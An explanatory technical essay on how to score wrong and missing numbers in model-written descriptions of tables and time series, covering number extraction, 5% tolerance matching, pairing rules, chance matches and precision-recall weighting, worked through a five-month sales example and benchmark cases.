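# Measuring wrong and missing numbers in model-written descriptions of data

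## What a numeric claim is and how it can go wrong

Data-to-text generation is the task of turning structured data into ordinary prose. A language model receives an instruction and a table, chart or time series (values recorded over time), and writes a short description, such as a forecast from a list of temperatures, a match report from a score sheet or a caption for a sales chart. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, want the description to read fluently, follow the instruction and reflect the facts in the input. Getting the numbers right is harder than writing fluently, and a wrong figure does not make a sentence any less fluent.

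Many people read a description of data without seeing the data itself. Software was writing news from data before language models were. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* reported that the Associated Press was generating more than 3,000 stories on US company earnings each quarter, ten times what its staff had written before. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2026) observes that analysts, policymakers and journalists rarely inspect raw sequences and rely on descriptions to decide whether to look further. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) reports that a growing share of citizens get official statistics from chatbots, which select and summarise the figures in ways the user almost never sees. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026) points out that a blind or low-vision person may be unable to check a chart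 description against the chart.

### Five months of sales

Suppose a shop's monthly sales are 120, 135, 128, 150 and 142. The mean is 135, which happens to equal the second month's figure. A model writes this caption:

> Sales rose from 120 to a peak of 150, averaged 140 and ended at 155.

A person with the data to hand writes a reference caption:

> Sales rose from 120 to a peak of 150, averaged 135 and ended at 142.

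A *numeric claim* is a number in a generated text together with what it is supposed to measure. The model's caption contains four: a first month of 120, a peak of 150, a mean of 140 and a last month of 155. Both claims in "Sales averaged 150 and peaked at 135" are false, even though both numbers occur in the reference caption, because each number is paired with the wrong measure. Eliza and Rahman caution that in their automatic check of chart descriptions, too, a number that agrees with the source table may still belong to another category or series.

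A *reference value* is the number an evaluator checks a claim against. It can come from the data or from a reference description, which may omit some of the data. The third month's value of 128, for example, is in the data but not in the reference caption. If a model correctly mentions the dip to 128, an evaluator who has only the caption can't verify it.

Two of the model's four claims are exact. The mean of 140 is off by 5, a relative error of 5/135, or 3.7%. Evaluators usually let small deviations pass, and under a common tolerance of 5% this one counts as correct. That seems fair enough, since 135 rounded to the nearest ten is 140. The closing figure of 155 is off by 13, or 9.2%, which makes it a *wrong claim*: a numeric claim whose value lies outside the tolerance. It also does more damage than the percentage suggests. Sales fell in the last month, and the caption has them at a new high.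 (A careful reader could catch this one without the data, since 155 is above the stated peak.)

The two deviations also have different origins. The model only had to copy the last month's figure from the data, but it had to calculate the mean. *Generation Challenges*, the report on a 2021 competition to find errors in machine-written basketball stories, makes the same distinction, and both kinds of error were common. It counts 474 number errors in 60 training texts, nearly eight per text and more than any other type. Those texts came from older systems, so the rate is out of date, but copying and calculating are still separate sources of error.

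Suppose the caption had added that sales were "up 12% on last year". The data cover five months and include nothing about last year. This is an *unsupported number*, one that corresponds to nothing in the data or the reference. It may still be true. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) distinguishes such statements from contradictions. In its example, a text gives a phone a 320 × 320 display where the data list 320 × 240, which is incorrect. The same text places the phone's production in Finland, which can't be checked from the input because the data don't include where the phone was produced. A program that only looks for a matching value cannot tell these cases apart, because it finds no match in either.

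Numbers that state a bound fit this scheme badly. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) gives the example of an input that specifies a temperature above 22 °C. The output "above 21" follows from the input but loses information, "above 23" claims more than the input supports, and "below 22" contradicts it. By van Deemter's reading, one established scheme for classifying errors would label all three "incorrect number". The sales data raise the same problem, because "sales never fell below 100" is true even though 100 is in neither the data nor the reference.

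An *omission* is a reference value that the text does not report. Without its last clause, the model's caption would read "Sales rose from 120 to a peak of 150 and averaged 140." Every remaining claim passes the 5% test, but the 142 is missing, so readers can't tell that sales fell after the peak.

An evaluator turns such observations into a score by extracting the numbers from the text, matching them to reference values, counting the successes and combining the counts. *Precision* is the share of the numbers in the text that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the reference values that the text reports correctly. Three of the four numbers in the model's caption are correct, and they cover three of the four reference values, so precision and recall are both 3/4. The shortened caption has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. "Sales peaked at 150" has a precision of 1/1 and a recall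 of 1/4.

So leaving out the wrong 155 raises precision from 0.75 to 1 and does not change recall. A wrong claim about a reference value lowers both precision and recall, while an omission lowers only recall. Ranking models by precision alone therefore favours terse ones, and the result of the last step depends on how the evaluator weights precision and recall.

### Why word overlap misses wrong numbers

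For a long time, researchers scored generated text by comparing its words with those of a reference text. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which came from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the generated text is shorter than the reference. The related score ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

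Take the reference caption and change only its last number, from 142 to 155. Without punctuation the caption has 15 words and numbers, 14 of which still match. So do 13 of the 14 two-word runs, 12 of the 13 three-word runs and 11 of the 12 four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so no penalty applies, and

BLEU = (14/15 × 13/14 × 12/13 × 11/12)^(1/4) = (11/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.93.

A closing figure of 143 would give the same 0.93, and so would one of nine million. The size of the error does not enter the formula. Its position does, as a few variants of the caption show:

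| Change to the reference caption | Numbers correct within 5% | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ended at 155" for "ended at 142" | 3 of 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "averaged 140" for "averaged 135" | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| both (the model's caption) | 3 of 4 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| "finished at 142" for "ended at 142" | 4 of 4 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| "Sales opened at 120, climbed as high as 150 and closed at 142, with a mean of 135" | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.36 |

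The harmless approximation lowers BLEU more than the false closing figure does, only because it is mid-sentence, where it breaks more runs of words. Writing "finished" for "ended" also lowers the score more than getting the last month wrong. The complete rewording scores zero, even though every number in it is exact, because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that these scores weigh all parts of a text equally, although a few words may carry most of the meaning, so a small factual change has little effect when the rest of the text overlaps heavily. *ChartCap* (2025) adds that an accurate caption scores lower when the reference is itself inaccurate or too brief. Real captions also score much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. The models that Zhou and colleagues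 tested had BLEU scores between 0.03 and 0.13 against human-rewritten captions. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on wording, and a changed digit can lower it only slightly.

Newer scores compare meanings rather than words by using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that similar texts get similar lists. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggle with numerical detail, such as the difference between market share growing by 2% and growing by 20%. A similarity score built on such a model could well have the same weakness.

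Zhou and colleagues call standard text scores "number-blind", and their benchmark, CaTS-Bench, adds two numeric measures. It tests captions for time series from 11 domains, including border crossings, COVID-19 cases and supermarket sales. Its main test set holds 1,746 captions that people rewrote from model drafts, covering every domain except air quality. The *numeric fidelity score* compares a caption's numbers with those in the human-rewritten caption and gives more weight to recall. *Statistical inference accuracy* checks stated means, extremes and standard deviations against the data and does not penalise omission.

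### When silence is a failure

The question "What was the highest monthly figure?" has one answer, 150, and a model that gives no answer has failed. *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) assembles 18 time-series tasks, including finding maxima, averaging and comparing values. Each task specifies what the model has to produce, whereas an instruction to describe the sales leaves that open. Five months of data yield five values, a mean, a range, four month-on-month changes and more, and no sensible one-sentence caption could include them all. Zhou and colleagues argue for studying captions because, although a calculator can reliably compute the mean, someone still has to decide whether it is worth mentioning.

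That makes omission hard to define. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, defines it as leaving out *important* information, and adds that most generated descriptions are summaries, which need not include unimportant data and may be less useful if they do. By that definition, it is reasonable for a caption to leave out the 128. Van Deemter reaches a similar conclusion using logic. If a text is meant to express the whole input, it omits something whenever the input does not follow from it. Nearly every caption would fail that test, because captions should include only the most important parts of the input.

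But a description can mislead by leaving something out. In van Deemter's example, a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, so listeners infer that none is coming, and then the hurricane hits. "Sales rose from 120 to a peak of 150" can mislead in the same way. Both numbers are exact, but a reader will probably assume that sales are still at their peak, even if they have since fallen.

Researchers have given omission less attention than false statements. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found 96 hits for "hallucination", the usual word for untrue statements in generated text, and none for "omission". This is partly because omissions are harder to check. In *OmitEHR*, a study of summaries of patient records, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) note that a checker can look for false statements by going through the claims in the text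 one by one, but has no fixed list to go through when looking for omissions. They split the problem into judging whether a piece of information is salient enough to belong in the summary and judging whether the summary covers it. For numbers, coverage is easier to judge than salience, which depends on who is reading and why.

Some tasks specify in advance which values a text must include. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an omission only when the missing value belongs to a required subset of the table, as when a model has to identify all teams with more than five wins and skips one. Where the instruction names no subset, evaluators can measure how much of the content a text covers alongside how many errors it contains. Song and colleagues did so to make sure that their models had not lowered their error rates by saying less. This precaution was reasonable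 because a model they trained on restaurant descriptions, instead of their chosen training set, had competitive error counts in some of the simpler domains but substantially lower coverage.

Another option is to use a reference caption and treat the values one person chose to include as the required subset. In the sales example, the required values were 120, 150, 135 and 142 because the reference writer picked them. Another writer might have kept the dip to 128 and dropped the mean, and the same model caption would then have a different recall.

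## Extracting numbers and matching them within a tolerance

A program has to find the numbers in both the reference caption and the model's text. In "sales slipped by 8 in the fifth month, to 142", it has to work out that 8 is a negative change, that 142 is a level, and that "fifth" only identifies the month. A mistake at this stage looks the same as a mistake by the model. If the program misses the 142, the model's text loses credit for a number it contains.

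### Finding the numbers

The cheap method is a regular expression, a search pattern such as "an optional minus sign, some digits, and perhaps a decimal point with more digits". It gives the same output on every run. On the model's sales caption it returns 120, 150, 140 and 155, which is all an evaluator needs. Ordinary prose causes more trouble:

| In the text | The pattern returns | The writer meant |
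|---|---|---|
| 2,500 visitors | 2 and 500 | 2,500 |
| 2.5K visitors | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| a range of 120-150 | 120 and −150 | 120 and 150 |
| fell by 8 | 8 | −8 |
| twelve stores | nothing | 12 |
| 6.5 deaths per 1000 people | 6.5 and 1000 | 6.5, in a unit that contains 1000 |
| a low in 2020 | 2020 | a date |

Longer patterns fix most of these rows. The sign is harder to extract because it is in the verb. If the reference gives the last month's change as −8 and the program extracts 8 from the correct claim "fell by 8", the relative error is 16/8, or 200%. Ignoring all signs fixes this, but the program then also accepts "rose by 8", which is wrong.

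Normalisation puts different ways of writing a quantity into one form. In *ChartAgent*, a system that answers questions about charts, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-4o to rewrite both the system's answer and the true one before a program compares them. "4K" becomes 4,000 and "seven" becomes 7. An answer of 2.5 km becomes 2,500 when the true answer is in metres, and two days become 48 when it is in hours. They checked 100 examples from each of two datasets by hand and found over 97% of the rewrites accurate. The errors were mostly in convoluted answers with several entangled numbers. Captions are often like this too, so the 97% may not carry over from short answers to whole descriptions.

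In one of their examples, the normaliser converts "5K" to 5 when the true answer is 5, presumably because the chart already counts in thousands. The right reading of "K" therefore depends on the chart, but a normaliser that is given the true answer can use whichever reading matches it. An answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand could then be counted as correct.

A language model can also extract a number together with its meaning. To measure statistical inference accuracy, Zhou and colleagues give each caption to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and request four labelled values: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the series. The model returns a null for any statistic the caption omits, which separates omissions from errors. A regular expression could hardly identify these values, because writers state a mean in too many ways ("averaged", "hovered around",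 "typically about").

The check covers only those four statistics. In the sales caption, it would pass the maximum of 150 and the mean of 140 but would not check the false closing figure. The instructions also tell the model to skip all-time statistics, because captions often compare a period with its history. The check would therefore miss a 53% error in one caption about farm productivity in Malawi, where a model gave the historical mean as 94.84 and the reference caption has 61.88.

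For the numeric fidelity score, Zhou and colleagues collect every number in the reference caption except dates. Dates can be difficult to filter out. A rule that drops every whole number between 1900 and 2100 also drops the 2,050 in "a daily diet of 2,050 kilocalories". Some captions include a note such as "2015=100", which contains both a year and an index value.

A score that ignores dates also gives full credit to claims that pair the right value with the wrong date. One model wrote that an index of farm inputs in El Salvador peaked at 102.48 in 2018. The value is exact, but the index peaked in 2017.

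### What to compare them with

A reference caption determines which values matter, but an evaluator has to check any number that isn't in it, such as the dip to 128, against the data.

Researchers were extracting facts from generated text and checking them against the data before language models took over the task. Garneau and Lamontagne (2021), in *Trainable Ranking Models to Evaluate the Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Neural Generator*, describe a 2017 method in which a model extracts relations from the generated text to rebuild the table behind it, and a program compares the extracted entries with the original table's as strings. They also describe PARENT, a score that compares the text's word sequences with both the table and the reference text. Comparing strings doesn't allow for rounding, so "2.5K" does not match "2,500" and "about 140" does not match "135".

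Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, check numbers against the source and the reference separately. Their Composite Hallucination Index scores summaries of documents for invented entities, relations and quantities. For quantities, a program collects the numbers in the source, a reference summary and the generated summary, then sorts each number by which of the three contain it. In the sales captions, the 128 would count as "over focus" if a model mentioned it, because it is in the data but not in the reference. The 12% rise on last year is in neither, so it would count as "negative hallucination", their term for pure fabrication. A reference number missing from the generated summary counts as "lost focus", meaning an omission. Separating these cases is more informative than putting all unmatched numbers in a single list.

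However, the term for lost focus in the formula that turns the sorted numbers into a score seems to be reversed. The term is 0.5 when the source, reference and summary all contain the same numbers, but 0 when the source and reference agree and every number in the summary is invented. Since a higher value lowers the score, the term offsets part of what good coverage adds elsewhere in the formula.

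Raw data are an incomplete reference. A caption may well describe a change from 120 to 150 as a 25% rise, even though no cell of the table contains 25. The evaluator can calculate common statistics beforehand. CaTS-Bench stores the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each series and withholds them from the models it tests.

That stops being practical with large tables. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *T2R-bench*, have models write reports on industrial tables with an average of 30,183 rows. Nobody can list in advance every share, ratio and subtotal that a report might draw from such a table. Their Numerical Accuracy Criterion therefore starts from the report:

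1. A program splits the report into sentences and uses regular expressions to pick out groups of sentences that contain numbers.
2. A language model turns each group into questions to which the stated numbers are the answers.
3. Three code-writing models each produce a program that computes the answer from the table.
4. If at least two of the three results agree, the evaluator compares that result with the number in the report. Otherwise the evaluator discards the question.

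For the sales caption, "averaged 140" would become something like "What were average monthly sales?", and the programs would return 135. The question names the quantity, so a true value attached to the wrong quantity should fail. This reference is the most flexible of the four because it can cover any quantity that someone can ask about.

The discarding is the weak point because it removes noise, but not at random. Three models are likely to disagree on difficult calculations, which a report writer is also likely to get wrong. Unsupported numbers may also go unpenalized. No program can compute a 12% rise on last year from five months of data, so the runs will probably fail or disagree, and the claim is then left out of the score instead of counting against the report. Omissions generate no questions, and Zhang and colleagues measure coverage separately, by how closely the report's sentences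 resemble a list of key points that annotators have checked.

### What counts as a match

Given two sets of numbers, the evaluator needs a rule for when two of them agree. Katwe and colleagues use four, from strict to lenient:

- **Exact.** The values are identical after normalisation, so "2,500" matches "2.5K".
- **Within 5%.** "Approximately 2.5 million" matches 2,487,000, from which it differs by about 0.5%.
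- **Derived.** The value follows by arithmetic from values in the source. If the source has $1.2 billion for the first quarter and $1.3 billion for the second, a summary may give $2.5 billion for the half-year.
- **Temporal.** A calendar converts relative dates, so that "last Tuesday" in an article matches the day it refers to.

A number counts as matched if any one of the four rules applies. The program also labels each number with the nearest noun phrase or name, to distinguish $4.2 billion as an acquisition price from $4.2 billion as annual revenue. But it uses these labels only to choose among several possible matches, so a summary that gives the acquisition price as the revenue would still pass.

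The sales caption shows how large an error this matching can accept. Its closing figure of 155 is 9.2% above the true value of 142, but only 3.3% above 150, the peak in the data. The program therefore matches 155 to the peak and accepts the false claim that sales ended at 155.

### Pairing the numbers in the sales caption

The rule for pairing numbers can change a score as much as the tolerance can. Zhou and colleagues describe their rule for the numeric fidelity score in a July 2025 thesis, an earlier account of CaTS-Bench. For each number in the reference caption, a program finds the closest number in the generated caption and records a match if the relative error is at most 5%. This is *value-only matching*, which pairs numbers by closeness without checking what each number describes. The rule also allows two reference numbers to be matched to the same number in the generated caption.

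The reference caption contains 120, 150, 135 and 142. The model's caption contains 120, 150, 140 and 155. The first two reference numbers have exact matches. The program matches the mean, 135, to 140, which is 3.7% away. It also matches the closing value, 142, to 140, which is 1.4% away. Recall is therefore 4/4, but the program has counted the model's mean twice, once as the mean and once as last month's sales.

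A stricter rule lets each number in the text serve only once. Then 135 and 142 compete for the 140, one of them stays without a partner, and recall is 3/4. Under *labelled matching*, the program compares a number only with the reference value for the quantity it claims to describe: mean with mean, last month with last month. The mean passes, the closing value fails, and recall is again 3/4. Tightening the tolerance to 2% separates the two rules:

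| Pairing rule | Recall at 5% | Recall at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest number, which may serve repeatedly | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Nearest number, each serving once | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Labelled matching | 3/4 | 2/4 |

At 2%, the stated mean and closing value are both wrong, but only labelled matching detects this. The value-only rules still match 142 with 140. At 5%, one-to-one pairing gets the right total, but for the wrong reason. If the program prefers the closest pair, it pairs 140 with 142 and reports the mean as missing, so anyone using the output to find the model's mistake would look in the wrong place.

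Precision has the same problem. Matching each number in the text to the nearest number in the reference caption pairs 155 with 150, which is within the 5% tolerance. Precision is then also 4/4, even though the text contains a false claim.

Real captions behave like this as well. CaTS-Bench includes a series of Papua New Guinea's annual death rate from 2017 to 2021. The reference caption gives a mean of 6.52 deaths per 1000 people, a dip to 6.4 in 2020 and a peak of 6.68 in 2021, and adds that the global rate rose from 7.53 to 8.57. The open model Idefics 2 wrote a caption that contains, besides years, only two different values: 6.51 for 2017 and 6.68 for 2021. Under the nearest-number rule, these two cover three reference values. The 6.51 is within 5% of both 6.52 and 6.4, so the caption earns credit for a mean and a low point that it never mentions. (It also describes the rate as rising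 ever since 2017, which the dip contradicts.)

An extractor that removes only dates will keep the 1000 in the reference caption as a sixth reference value. A caption that leaves out "per 1000 people" then misses a number, which would lower the recall for Idefics 2 from 3/5 to 3/6.

Labelled matching avoids most of this, but it needs labels. A language model can label four standard statistics with a short prompt. If a caption mentions the second-highest week before Christmas, both that number and the reference number need descriptions precise enough to compare, and a mislabelled number counts as an error or an omission. People still use value-only matching mostly because it's much easier to build.

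### Where the 5% comes from

In symbols, a claimed value c matches a reference value r at relative tolerance t if

|c − r| / |r| ≤ t.

For a positive reference value r and a tolerance t, claims from (1 − t)r to (1 + t)r pass. At 5%, the range for the mean of 135 is 128.25 to 141.75. The reference value has to be in the denominator because the formula isn't symmetric. At the same tolerance, a claim of 95 passes against a reference value of 100, but a claim of 100 against a reference value of 95 has an error of 5.3% and fails.

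The 5% tolerance came into this field from questions about charts. Early datasets had answers of yes or no, or words and whole numbers from a fixed list, so a program could check for an exact match. In *PlotQA*, Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) built 28.9 million questions about charts of real data. Most of the answers were not in any such list, and many were decimals, such as the price of diesel in a given year. The team considered an exact match too strict for decimals and accepted any answer within 5% of the correct value. They did not explain why they chose 5%.

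A 5% tolerance is not generous for values read off a picture. People who answered 5,860 of the PlotQA questions got 80.47% right under this rule, and Methani and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to numerical precision. When someone misjudges the top of a bar, the size of the error on the axis depends little on the bar's height. An error of 10 units is 1% of a bar at 1,000 but 20% of a bar at 50. An absolute tolerance, such as 1% of the axis, would suit this kind of error better than a relative one.

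*ChartQA* (2022) adopted the figure for a different reason, to allow for small inaccuracies when software extracts the data from the chart image. It then became the convention. Kaur and colleagues list ten chart benchmarks and models that use it, including *PlotQA* and *ChartQA*. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (September 2026) still uses it.

Kaur and colleagues warn that language models that judge answers directly may enforce a 5% limit inconsistently or miss small deviations. Their method uses a model for normalising and ordinary arithmetic for the comparison.

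The original reason doesn't apply to CaTS-Bench. The models get every value of the series as text along with the plot, so they don't have to estimate heights. Zhou and colleagues justify the 5% tolerance by common practice and by the need to allow for rounding and natural approximations.

Rounding to two significant digits changes a number by at most 4.8% (the worst case is 1.05, which becomes 1.0 or 1.1), so a 5% tolerance is just enough to accept every correct rounding to two digits. With three digits, the largest error is about 0.5%. A 5% limit is therefore defensible for "averaged about 140", but poor for a figure that the model only had to copy. If sales fell from 150 to 142 in the last month, a caption that gives the last figure as 149 passes, even though it makes the fall 1 instead of 8.

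### Other ways to set the limit

With a fixed cut-off of 5%, a number that is off by 4.9% counts as fully correct, while one that is off by 5.1% counts as made up. A graded score avoids this sudden change. In the thesis version of the numeric fidelity score, Zhou and colleagues give each matched number a value of 1 − min(relative error, tolerance) and call the average *accuracy*. If we ignore the double counting of the 140, the sales caption has errors of 0, 0, 3.7% and 1.4%, so its accuracy is 0.987.

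But this score can only range from 0.95 to 1, because the average excludes numbers with an error above 5%. Dividing each error by the tolerance first would separate the same numbers more clearly, by spreading their scores over the whole range from 0 to 1. The stated mean of 140 would then score 1 − 3.7/5, or 0.26, while an exact figure would still score 1. Whether 0.26 is too low for a 3.7% error is a matter of judgment.

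Relative tolerance works poorly near zero. If prices rose by 0.2% and a caption says 0.3%, the relative error is 50%, although few readers would mind the difference. If the true change is zero, the formula divides by zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning* replaces any denominator smaller than 0.00000001 with 0.00000001. This avoids division by zero, but the tolerance around a true zero is then so small that in practice only an exact zero passes.

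An absolute floor works better. For example, an evaluator could accept any error up to 0.5 or 2% of the reference value, whichever is larger. The 0.5 limit applies to reference values below 25, and the 2% limit applies above that. The stated 0.3% now passes against 0.2%, but so does −0.2%, which turns a rise into a fall. A floor also depends on the unit. An error of 0.5 is negligible in monthly sales of 135, but for the death rate in Papua New Guinea it would allow anything from 6.02 to 7.02, a wider range than the entire series covers. Evaluators who use a floor need to choose it for each quantity, or at least for each dataset.

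The tolerance can also depend on how many digits the writer stated. If the true rate is 6.52, "The rate averaged 6.5" is correct because it implies a value between 6.45 and 6.55, while "The rate averaged 6.49" is wrong because it implies one between 6.485 and 6.495. This fits how people read numbers, since extra decimals suggest extra knowledge. The tolerance needs an upper limit, though, because "about 100", read as one significant digit, would cover everything from 50 to 150. Trailing zeros are also ambiguous. A mean of 140 could be right if the writer rounded to the nearest ten but wrong if the writer meant the nearest unit, and the text alone doesn't show which.

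### When the band is wider than the data

When the correct year is 2020, a 5% tolerance accepts any answer within 101 years, so a caption that dates the event to 1925 passes with a relative error of 4.7%. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. Its example is 2008 and 2009, which would otherwise count as equal.

Relative error doesn't work for years because it only makes sense when zero means "none", and the calendar's zero is a convention. Temperatures have a milder form of the same problem. The thesis on CaTS-Bench introduces the task with a week in San Diego when the daily average temperature ranged from 61 to 65 °F, with a mean of 62.86 °F. A caption that gave the mean as 65 °F would be off by 3.4% and would pass. In Celsius, the same mistake would be 18.3 against 17.1, an error of 6.9%, and would fail.

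A death rate does have a true zero, but the series for Papua New Guinea has another problem: it hardly moves. Its lowest value is 6.40, its highest 6.68 and its mean 6.52. The bands at 5% are:

| Statistic | True value | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6.40 | 6.08 to 6.72 |
| Mean | 6.52 | 6.19 to 6.85 |
| Maximum | 6.68 | 6.35 to 7.01 |

Every value in the series lies in all three bands. A caption could swap the minimum and the maximum, or give the first year's figure as the mean, and statistical inference accuracy would still count every statement as correct. Labelled matching doesn't help, because the labels agree and the tolerance accepts the wrong values. The same happens in any series of positive values whose highest value exceeds its lowest by no more than 5% of the lowest; here the gap is 4.4%.

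After fine-tuning (further training on CaTS-Bench captions), Idefics 2 put the mean at 6.49, an error of only 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues present this as a successful inference, but the series is so flat that a model could do nearly as well by picking one of the five values at random. For a flat series, it might be fairer to measure the error as a share of the range. The 6.49 would then be off by 11%, and a swapped minimum and maximum would be off by 100%.

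In the caption about Malawi, a fine-tuned model gave the mean of the series as 99.88, when the true mean is 98.93. Zhou and colleagues present this as an example of failure, but the error is 0.96%, so the claim counts as correct under their own tolerance.

### Matches by luck

A wide tolerance also lets invented numbers pass by accident. To estimate how often, suppose a program compares a random number from a text with n reference values at a tolerance t. Suppose too that the number is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from a range of D decades, so that each decade, such as 1 to 10 or 100 to 1,000, is equally likely.

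On that scale, using natural logarithms, the band around any reference value has the same width:

ln((1 + t)r) − ln((1 − t)r) = ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) ≈ 2t.

The reference value r cancels out. If the n bands don't overlap and all lie within the range, they cover a length of about 2nt. The whole range has a length of D ln 10, or about 2.3 for each decade. The chance of a match is the ratio of the two:

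P ≈ 2nt / (D ln 10).

A wrong number can fall within tolerance of a reference value by chance. If wrong numbers are spread evenly on a log scale over D decades, the probability is about 2nt/(D ln 10) for n reference values and a tolerance of t, assuming the matching ranges don't overlap. With ten reference values and a 5% tolerance, the probability is 14% over three decades, or 43% over one decade if the model at least gets the order of magnitude right. Tightening the tolerance to 2% reduces these figures to 6% and 17%.

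Chance matches raise recall most in long texts, because the nearest-number rule counts a reference value as recalled if any number in the text falls within its tolerance band. A single random number in the right decade has a 4.3% probability of doing so. With twenty such numbers, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.957²⁰, or about 59%. A caption with twenty random numbers of the right magnitude would therefore recall, by chance alone, more than half of the reference values on average.

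These figures are probably too low for real errors, because models write false numbers near the data rather than evenly across a decade. With the five months of sales as the reference, the 5% bands overlap (114 to 126 around 120, 121.6 to 134.4 around 128, and so on) and together cover everything from 114 to 157.5. Any false figure within the range of the data, or slightly beyond it, will therefore match some month.

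Accepting derived values raises the chance of a lucky match. From ten source values, an evaluator can form 45 sums of two and 45 differences. If all of these counted as reference values alongside the original ten, each with a 5% band, n would be 100, and the formula would return 145% over three decades. A probability can't exceed 1, so many of the bands must overlap, and together they may cover most of the range. Ten source values is realistic, since the financial articles in the test data of Katwe and colleagues contain 11.4 quantities on average. To bring the chance of a lucky match below 3% with 100 reference values over three decades, the tolerance would have to be about 0.1%.

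## Weighing wrong numbers against missing ones

After matching the numbers, an evaluator has three counts: *s*, the numbers stated in the text; *n*, the reference values; and *c*, the stated numbers that are correct. Precision is c/s and recall is c/n, assuming for now that each correct number matches a different reference value. Combining the three counts into a single score requires deciding how much a false number counts relative to a missing one.

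### The weighted F-score

The usual choice is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, called an F-score:

F = 1 / (a/P + (1 − a)/R).

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the score is precision, and at a = 0 it is recall. Substituting the counts gives a form that is easier to read:

F = c / (a·s + (1 − a)·n).

The score is c, the number of correct values, divided by a weighted average of how many numbers the text states (weight a) and how many the reference contains (weight 1 − a). Each false number adds a to the denominator. Each omission adds nothing to the denominator but leaves c one lower than it could have been.

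Many papers write the same score with a parameter β instead:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where β² = (1 − a)/a.

A weight of 0.3 on precision gives β = √(0.7/0.3), or about 1.53. When precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall raises the score β² (about 2.33) times as much as an equal gain in precision. The two gains raise the score by the same amount when recall is β times as high as precision. Only in this narrow sense is β the number of times recall matters more than precision, as people often describe it.

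An ordinary average of precision and recall is simpler than the harmonic mean, but it can be moderate even when one of the two is very low. A caption that gives only one of ten expected numbers, and gives it exactly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

### Two captions for the same data

Suppose a reference has 10 values. Caption A has 4 numbers, all correct. Caption B has 14, of which 8 are correct and 6 are false. B gives the reader twice as many correct numbers as A, but the reader can't tell which of B's numbers to believe.

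| Score | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone (a = 1) | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| F-score, a = 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| F-score, a = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| F-score, a = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Recall alone (a = 0) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The captions tie where 4/(10 − 6a) = 8/(10 + 4a), which gives a precision weight of a = 0.625. B scores higher at any lower weight, including equal weights, even though 43% of its numbers are false. The result also depends on the type of average. An ordinary average with equal weights gives A 0.70 and B 0.69, so A scores higher.

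A points system, like those some examiners use for multiple-choice tests, makes the weighting explicit. Each correct number adds one point and each wrong one subtracts k points. A gets 4 and B gets 8 − 6k, so they tie at k = 2/3. If a wrong number cancels a correct one (k = 1), A wins by 4 points to 2.

It may seem that this system needs a second penalty, for omissions. It doesn't. Let a correct number earn v, a wrong one cost w and each reference value that the text fails to report correctly cost o. There are n − c such values, and the total is

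vc − w(s − c) − o(n − c) = (v + o)c − w(s − c) − on.

The last term is the same for every caption of the same data, so it can't affect the ranking. Without it, the formula reduces to the points system, with k = w/(v + o). Raising the penalty for omissions therefore has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the penalty for errors. An evaluator who wants to be stricter about both has to decide how much to raise each penalty, because only the ratio k affects the ranking.

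### When a guess pays

B has four more correct numbers and six more wrong ones than A. Whether B is better depends on whether it is worth stating a set of numbers when 40% of them are correct.

Under the points system, a number with probability p of being correct earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is positive when

p > k/(1 + k).

At k = 2/3 the threshold is 40%, which is why the captions tie there.

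For the F-score, let D stand for the denominator, a·s + (1 − a)·n. One more number changes the expected score from c/D to (c + p)/(D + a). The score goes up when

p > a·c/D = a·F.

So a number is worth stating when its probability of being correct exceeds *a* times the caption's current score. When the two captions tie, both score 0.64, so the threshold is again 0.625 × 0.64 = 40%.

| Rule | Threshold for adding to A | Threshold for adding to B |
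|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0% | 0% |
| F-score, a = 0.3 | 15% | 21% |
| F-score, a = 0.5 | 29% | 33% |
| F-score, a = 0.7 | 48% | 44% |
| Precision alone | 100% | 57% |
| Points, k = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Points, k = 3 | 75% | 75% |

At a = 0.3, the threshold can't exceed 30%, because F is never above 1. A guess with only a 25% chance of being right raises A's expected score from 0.488 to 0.500. At a = 0.7, the same guess lowers it from 0.69 to 0.65.

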